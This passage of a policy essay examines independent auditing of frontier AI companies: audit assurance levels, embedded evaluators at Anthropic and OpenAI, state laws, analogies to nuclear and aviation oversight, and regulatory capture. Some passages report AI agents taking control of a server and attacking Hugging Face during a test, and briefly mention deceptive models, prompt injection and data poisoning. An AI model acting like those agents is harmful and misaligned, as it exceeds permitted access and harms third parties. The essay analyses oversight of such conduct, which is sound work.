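Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal unannounced training runs or internal deployments. If the company can't account for its chips, it either doesn't fully understand its own activities or is hiding some of them. Governance records help auditors decide how far to trust the company's other evidence, since a risk report is less credible if its author's bonus depended on the launch.

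### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last two weeks or several years, and readers need to know how much confidence to place in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Some mistakes in the company's claims about that system |
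| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of important systems, samples of training and test logs, compute records, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Mistakes in a wider range of systems and company practices |
| 3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, detailed logs, any area that causes concern | Subtler mistakes and some deliberate deception |
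| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed for a full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor about anything important |

Auditors can already work at level 1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. For that review, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, Anthropic's written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

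At level 2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined was the one customers use. They would also read escalation logs to see how staff make decisions in practice. At OpenAI, these should include the records from 27 June, when the on-call staff let the hacking test continue. Nobody can yet do a level 3 or 4 audit, but Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets during audits and evaluators agreed on standard methods. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art.

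The levels measure how confident the auditor is, so a careful audit could conclude with moderate confidence that a company is reckless. A company that advertised a "level 2 audit" without the findings would tell customers almost nothing about its safety. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

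Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They may gain if companies accept the proposal, which is a reason to be sceptical about how much auditing they recommend. Their argument for examining whole companies doesn't depend on who makes it, and the events of the following summer supported it.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

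In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test models and safeguards, observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

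On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

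Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. The letter allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings, but an evaluator who hopes to renew a contract still has some reason to please the client.

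The evaluator METR has much better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and legally privileged material, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

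UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. In mid-October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, so Accenture had apparently not yet received the access Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

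Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. People who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to see problems as the staff do. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to them. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

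### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's four assessors began with narrower assignments, of which Apollo Research's is the broadest. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment, or that of their successors, during training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mostly produce findings for OpenAI's researchers, a role closer to consulting than to inspection.

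Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its review of OpenAI's tests in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests, which look for problems such as deception and manipulation. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI provides the computing power but pays no fee.

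OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, it decides on requests for more access, and it can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so it could find a serious fault in one and be unable to tell the public. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see which areas the company didn't want examined.

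Transluce itself says that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to the same article, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees for Apollo to interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

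That rule defeats much of the purpose of an embedded evaluator. An employee who is worried about a manager may well keep quiet if the company will hear about the conversation first, especially so soon after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce plans a follow-up in early 2027 that would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model, a governance question the current pilot leaves out.

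As thezvi observes, none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. METR's access at Anthropic looks sufficient for level 2 of the proposed audit levels. OpenAI's assessors will see some level 2 material, but they can't examine enough of the company's decisions to assess it as a whole.

### Money and people

Evaluators may soon have more access than they can use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site over three visits. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading each for half a minute would have taken three people nearly five working weeks each. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that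 these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the article's harsh tone somewhat, but the investigators themselves acknowledged these limits.

Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR (2025) said in November 2025 that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, almost five times that amount. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. For comparison, the $1 billion Accenture expects to invest comes to $200 million a year.

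Evaluators with deep access also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers that limit access for security reasons therefore have a reasonable concern, but they can address much of it by supplying the computers and keeping the data on site.

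Few companies need frontier audits, so an auditor that relies on fees could depend on one or two clients. The same dependence contributed to the failure of auditors at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, frontier companies would pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Auditors would then be less likely to lose income over a harsh report, provided that the companies didn't control who received the money.

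British and American government institutes already test some models before release, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. They propose that private auditors do most of the inspections while governments set standards and punish negligent auditors. They also suggest a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

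### Legal duties on internal practice

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their internal practices and to follow it. The framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights, reviews safeguards before a launch or extensive internal use, uses third parties to assess risks, and ensures that staff carry out these practices. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives officials information about models the public has never seen. The law requires a company to explain how it uses third parties but does not require it to hire an auditor.

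From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act adds an office with its own staff, within the state's Department of Financial Services, to supervise developers. It also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The New York and California laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, let states punish companies that break their published promises, but leave it largely to the companies to decide what to promise.

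The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making safety culture a duty. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta has refused to. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must assign responsibility for managing that risk, give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The code says that in such a culture, leaders set clear expectations, staff can challenge decisions, and pay doesn't encourage excessive risk. The other signs it lists are anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and managers acting on the reports they receive.

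A company could satisfy some of these on paper, for instance by sending everyone an annual email about whistleblowing, but others are hard to fake for long. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test most models with systemic risk, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can demand documents, have independent experts examine a model, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

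The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, carries no comparable powers. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is more than SB 53 required of them in 2025. But the accord is voluntary, and each company can decide what kind of auditor satisfies it. OpenAI presented its four contracts as support for its commitments under the accord. Those contracts might well satisfy the accord but give less access than Altman had promised a few weeks before it.

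### The federal bills

Some members of Congress want to make outside checks compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside experts would judge whether each company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill partly because the bill would create a market for this work, drawing in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That could relieve the shortage of evaluators. But if developers could choose their own verifiers, the verifiers might compete by being lenient.

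Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would rely on the government instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them.

The main dispute over federal legislation is whether it should replace state laws. Companies reasonably complain that they must follow several states' definitions and deadlines at once. Congress could address this by setting a minimum standard that states may exceed, or by forbidding states to regulate the subject. The draft bill that Wiblin criticised would block most state AI laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. If Congress blocked state rules without passing equivalent federal ones, employees could lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers, and developers could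 legally abandon their frameworks.

The draft would let officials go to court to halt a dangerous training run, but that power would be useful only if they had good information. When OpenAI's agents took control of a server in June 2026, nobody in government appears to have known, so no official could have gone to court.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to inspect each other's plants and share lessons from incidents. Eighteen months before the meltdown, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island. The operators at Davis-Besse recovered, but nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned from it.

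Every couple of years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that includes staff from other plants spends about two weeks at a site. The inspectors watch people work, interview them and give the plant a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but executives learn how they compare with their peers, and the industry's collective insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the system *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

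The system appears to have worked well. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output around 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But government regulation and changes of ownership also contributed, and there was no comparison group of plants without INPO.

Peer pressure had limits, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it took a government order to make the company act. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant, but the managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives left.

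As with nuclear plants, an accident at one AI company could bring strict rules for all. But peer inspection would be much harder for AI companies. Most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and few secrets from one another, while OpenAI would not let Anthropic's engineers inspect its training runs. An organisation like METR could inspect the companies instead and pass on lessons without naming the company involved. The nuclear industry's confidential grades would be riskier to copy, because a public regulator with the power to close plants was also inspecting them.

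### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to do part of its certification work. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, though the aircraft makers pay them. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire, and flying became very safe under it.

FAA oversight failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

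A committee of the House of Representatives later published results from an internal survey Boeing ran in 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had a clear warning about its safety climate two years before the first crash.

Employees of METR or Apollo are in a better position than Boeing's were, because the company they assess doesn't decide their pay or promotion. Accenture's evaluators are somewhere in between. But independence alone is not enough. The FAA's own specialists were independent and still approved the aircraft, relying on Boeing to tell them what had changed. An embedded evaluator needs a way to learn of changes without waiting for the company to mention them, which is a strong argument for access to code, internal messages and employees of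 the evaluator's choosing.

### Whether anyone can audit culture

Culture is harder to inspect than software or sensors, because attitudes are invisible and people may behave better when an inspector is in the room. Inspectors in other industries have partly solved this problem. The Dutch central bank has examined behaviour and culture at financial firms since 2011. Its examiners, who include organisational psychologists, read internal documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings, where they can see whether anyone disagrees with the chief executive and how the others react.

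An inspector at an AI company could do much the same. If the minutes of a launch meeting record that everyone agreed, the inspector could read the messages that engineers sent the week before, which are hard to stage for an inspection that comes later. The inspector could also ask a junior tester and a vice president separately what the main worry had been. If the tester describes a serious problem that the vice president has never heard of, the inspector has learned something about the company's culture.

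Inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught it. A clean report from such an inspection is therefore weaker evidence about an organization's safety culture than a critical report.

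Evaluators could test how reliable their judgements are by having two teams examine the same company separately, write down how they expect it to behave under pressure, and compare conclusions before publishing. If the teams disagreed about whether managers act on warnings, readers would know not to put much weight on either grade.

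## The case for concentrating on the leading developers

Outside evaluators who work at OpenAI or Anthropic can't spend the same months examining a smaller developer or a hospital that relies on AI. The argument for concentrating such effort on the leading developers has five premises:

1. New severe dangers appear first at the leading developers.
2. These companies make decisive choices before they release a model, and only oversight of the company reaches those choices.
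3. The companies are few and rich, so oversight is cheap and they can bear the burden.
4. Outside effort can improve what they do.
5. Their practices spread to other developers.

On this argument, people who want AI governed well should put most of their effort into the leading companies. Whether that is right depends on how much of the danger comes from the leaders and how much of that outsiders can remove. Suppose the leaders account for 60 percent of serious risk, and a given budget would remove 2 percent of their share, which is 1.2 percentage points of total risk. If the same budget would remove 1 percent of everyone else's share, it would cut total risk by only 0.4 points. But if the leaders ignored most of what outsiders asked, and the budget removed only 0.5 percent of their share, the reduction would be 0.3 points, and the money would do more good in the wider field.

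The argument therefore holds only if the danger is concentrated at these companies, outsiders can improve them, and rules on customers and releases cannot address every important danger. Cheap oversight and the spread of good practice strengthen the argument but are not essential to it. For deliberate misuse, however, good practice does have to spread. Better safeguards at the leaders give lasting protection against misuse only if the followers adopt them too, because a criminal can wait for a less careful company to catch up.

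### Where new dangers appear

The company with the most capable model is usually the first to discover what such a model can do, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some risks of frontier models, such as skilled deception during training, differ in kind from those of less capable models. They think others differ in degree, such as help with biological weapons from a model that can also carry out long tasks by itself.

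They also describe a danger that depends more on how widely an AI system is used than on how capable it is. Hundreds of millions of people and businesses may rely on one system. Attackers could hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages, or plant material in its training data that makes it malfunction on a signal. Either attack could disrupt much of the economy at once, even if the model were useless for building weapons.

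But danger also depends on how people equip and use a model. A model that can find software flaws does little harm until someone gives it tools and internet access and lets it run. Many companies outside the leading group equip and run models in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agents, whose makers include start-ups, the German software companies SAP and n8n, and the Norwegian browser company Opera.

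Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this point, and deny that any model is safe in itself. They reply that the leading developers, or companies acting for them, will probably also build and control the most widely used systems. This answers the point well for the leaders' own agents. It answers it fairly well for agents that other companies build on rented models, since the developer can monitor the model and cut off access, but it doesn't cover agents built on downloaded weights.

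The leaders' head start may also be short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The length of the lead hardly matters for an accident inside a leading company, because the harm could happen before anyone catches up. The lead matters more for misuse, mainly because it gives defenders some months to prepare.

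### Choices that customers never see

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so that people can study a model before it helps build its successor. A rule about customers couldn't achieve this, because the model may not have customers yet. In a related example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer uses a model with a dangerous hidden flaw to train new models or guard its own network, and the flaw could then spread through the company's systems.

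Governments do have some influence over these choices because they can control releases. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. A company that expects such intervention has a reason to be more careful during training. Rules on how AI is used can also apply inside a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a rule could cover a developer that used an unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

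So it is an exaggeration to say that only oversight of the company reaches decisions made before release. But controls on releases don't cover tests, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack from inside an OpenAI test. The argument holds as long as release controls miss some dangers, and the attack is a clear example.

### What oversight costs, and who might capture it

Close oversight would be affordable if there are only five to ten American frontier firms, as Ball and Ramakrishnan count. Permanent teams of 30 inspectors at ten companies would require 300 people. At $500,000 per inspector, they would cost $150 million a year, less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to spend on embedded evaluation. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators and regulators have little time and technical competence to spare, which is another reason not to spread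 their attention over thousands of firms.

However, a few rich companies can organise easily and influence the people who oversee them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition is broad enough to include all successful lobbying. Capture is more worrying when a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees at the public's expense.

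AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know much more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for advice, and much of the expertise is inside companies with a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption.

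Incumbents can also gain from rules that are expensive to follow. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb easily and start-ups can't. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40 percent at one that earns $50 million.

Legislators can protect start-ups from the cost of regulation by exempting small companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this approach in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Clark said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The American state laws on frontier developers have such thresholds.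 A challenger would still face the cost once it had grown large enough, but a $20 million audit would add only 2 percent to a $1 billion annual research budget, and chips are a much bigger barrier to entry.

Other kinds of rule could protect incumbents more effectively. A regulator that has to approve every newcomer can refuse to. The Townhall column gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air travel and never approved a new major airline in 40 years. A limit on the pace of AI development could also protect the companies that were ahead when it began, by making it harder for rivals to overtake them.

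### The dispute over the companies' motives

Amodei (2026) proposed such a limit in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was promising to accept them. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law made it hard to coordinate. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver. Miller also reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours.

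Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting a cartel and regulatory approval in place of product liability. He also questioned METR's independence from Anthropic, and objected that the companies wanted evaluators like METR to police competitors that were not at the frontier.

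Other critics thought the companies were asking for too little oversight. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, who noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre and were planning to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of those evaluators, so he was partly criticising an arrangement that might benefit his employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said all the talk was dissipating the political will to do something useful.

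The companies also had financial motives. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that they were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

METR's ties to Anthropic appear to be indirect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers wider allegations about METR's donors, which Protos has not verified. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of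 their models for testing. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose Anthropic's evaluators, though they don't show that any of METR's findings are wrong.

Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei believe what they say about the risks. Their sincerity wouldn't prove that their preferred rules are good, because people can honestly believe in rules that favour their own company.

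Anthropic's later conduct gives both sides some support. In November it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei published an outline for a federal law on frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, he wrote that regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability, which answers one of Sacks's charges. But the delay supports Sacks's claim that Anthropic didn't need permission. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") adds that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic's newest came out in November, the month the company went public. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

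Sacks and the Townhall columnist would rely more on product liability, which costs a company more when its products do more harm. Liability would be a useful addition to oversight, but courts normally award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

ARI proposes a better safeguard against regulatory capture. Developers could advise on safety standards, but the government would set and enforce them and would have to approve any private assessors. It would assess developers itself until there were enough independent assessors. This would give officials considerable power, and the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping the people who hold the "kill switch" honest. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help keep officials honest.

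The danger of regulatory capture is a strong objection to letting the leading companies write the rules, and a good reason to distrust limits on the pace of development that they negotiate among themselves. But it does little to justify leaving them unsupervised, since they would keep their wealth and political influence even without supervision.

### What outside effort has achieved

Oversight, however well designed, is pointless if it doesn't change what companies do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz sets out two lists that give very different pictures of the company. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed disappointing choices Anthropic had made, and Amodei replied with choices that had required it to give something up.

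Besides the withdrawn pledge to pause, Calvin pointed to a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment, and to the draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's attacks on real companies were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Amodei listed Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its strict filters on biology questions, its delay of the Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to make some of them for other reasons.

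Most of Amodei's examples don't help show that outsiders can improve a company, because Anthropic might have made the same choices without any pressure. Companies that changed course after criticism provide better evidence. OpenAI dropped its lifetime non-disparagement terms after a former employee exposed them. Anthropic backed away from the letter to Congress and promised to rewrite part of the draft bill. Both times, the critics had a specific document to attack, and the company could fix the problem without delaying a product.

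Companies have been less reliable at keeping promises that were expensive or hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study of how well AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people identify AI-generated material, and worst on securing model weights. Some of the difference may be due to secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But ARI reports that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around safety commitments within two years.

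Outsiders have evidently made companies publish more and reverse some bad decisions, but they have been much less successful at holding companies to promises that competition made hard to keep. The argument for concentrating on the leading developers remains sound if much of the effort goes into legal duties and independent checks. It would be considerably weaker if persuasion were the only available method.

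### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best test of whether good practice spreads from the leaders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR's own proposal in 2023. The first company adopted a framework that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 developers had published frameworks.

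METR looked for nine common elements. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all of them. The nine later adopters are Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, and their frameworks are less complete:

| Element | Later adopters that include it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 9 |
| Some form of accountability | 9 |
| A process for updating the policy | 9 |
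| Security for model weights | 8 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 4 |

Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements, while Cohere included only four. The elements that could interrupt a company's work are among the least widely adopted. For example, a company whose framework has no capability thresholds can promise security and accountability without identifying a result that would require stronger safeguards.

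METR's count shows whether a framework includes an element but gives little indication of how strong that element is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and how large a safety margin they leave below them. Under some frameworks, the company would delete a dangerous model's weights, while under others it would only pause development.

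Followers have also reproduced some of the leaders' weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on searching for previously unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept.

It is also unclear how much of the spread was due to the leaders' example. Amodei (2026) thinks example is powerful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract staff, customers and good publicity, and rivals copy them to keep up. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, but he doesn't name the companies or the practices they adopted. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier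 Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

The timing suggests that governments played a large part in spreading frameworks. More than half of the frameworks counted in the 2025 international report were announced that year, after the companies had made a public promise to governments in Seoul. The leaders' example probably helped too, because it is hard for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. Their example also influenced the law. California's legislature cited the existing frameworks as best practice when it made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers, regardless of what those developers thought of Anthropic.

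Many companies have no such framework, including some that build powerful agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no safety framework for ten of its 30 agents. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had one, though the developers of the others may have unpublished policies. By contrast, only five of the 30 had no documented compliance standard, such as the SOC 2 audit of how a company protects data. Business customers often ask for SOC 2 reports before they buy, so large buyers may be able to spread AI safety practices by demanding them as well.

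In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published the second version of their own framework in July 2026 (cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). This shows that the idea has reached China, but not that companies such as DeepSeek have adopted it.

The evidence suggests that the leading developers' practices spread only partly to other developers, who have copied the form of the leaders' frameworks but often left out the most burdensome parts. This effect is too weak to rely on for preventing misuse.

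### The most careful company or the least careful

Someone who accepts the argument for concentrating on the leading developers still has to choose among them. The least careful company usually has the most room to improve. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 11.8 percent. Eliminating the careful company's risk would reduce this combined chance to 10 percent. Cutting the careless company's risk by only a fifth would reduce the combined chance slightly more, to 9.8 percent.

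But the careless company may not let anyone help. In this example, a careful company would be the better choice if the same effort cut its risk by a percentage more than five times as large as the cut at the careless company. That is possible when one company gives evaluators desks and laptops and another doesn't answer their emails. The careful company may also have the more capable model, in which case its mistakes could do more damage.

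Working with a careful company can also show that a new practice is feasible. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives legislators a working example of employee-level access. If it goes well, other companies will find it harder to claim that such access would make their work impossible.

The main risk of helping the careful company is that it may speed up the race. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade when even the best safety practices are inadequate. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, argues that Anthropic's presence makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Helping the company with security or incident response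 avoids much of this problem, because it does less to make the models more capable.

Competition also limits how careful one company can be by itself. If a developer is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. It may be able to do that once, but it can't keep doing so without falling behind. According to Diario TI, Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Rules that apply to every frontier developer would let the careful ones take more time without losing their position, and would also bind the careless ones that ignore persuasion.

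It makes sense to try new practices at companies that cooperate, then use the law to require the successful practices everywhere. For work inside a single company, OpenAI was probably the best choice in late 2026. It had some of the most capable models and serious, well-documented weaknesses, and it had begun to let outsiders in. Anthropic was more open but probably had less to fix. xAI had shown less interest in getting help, though it had more to fix.

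## The case for governing the wider field

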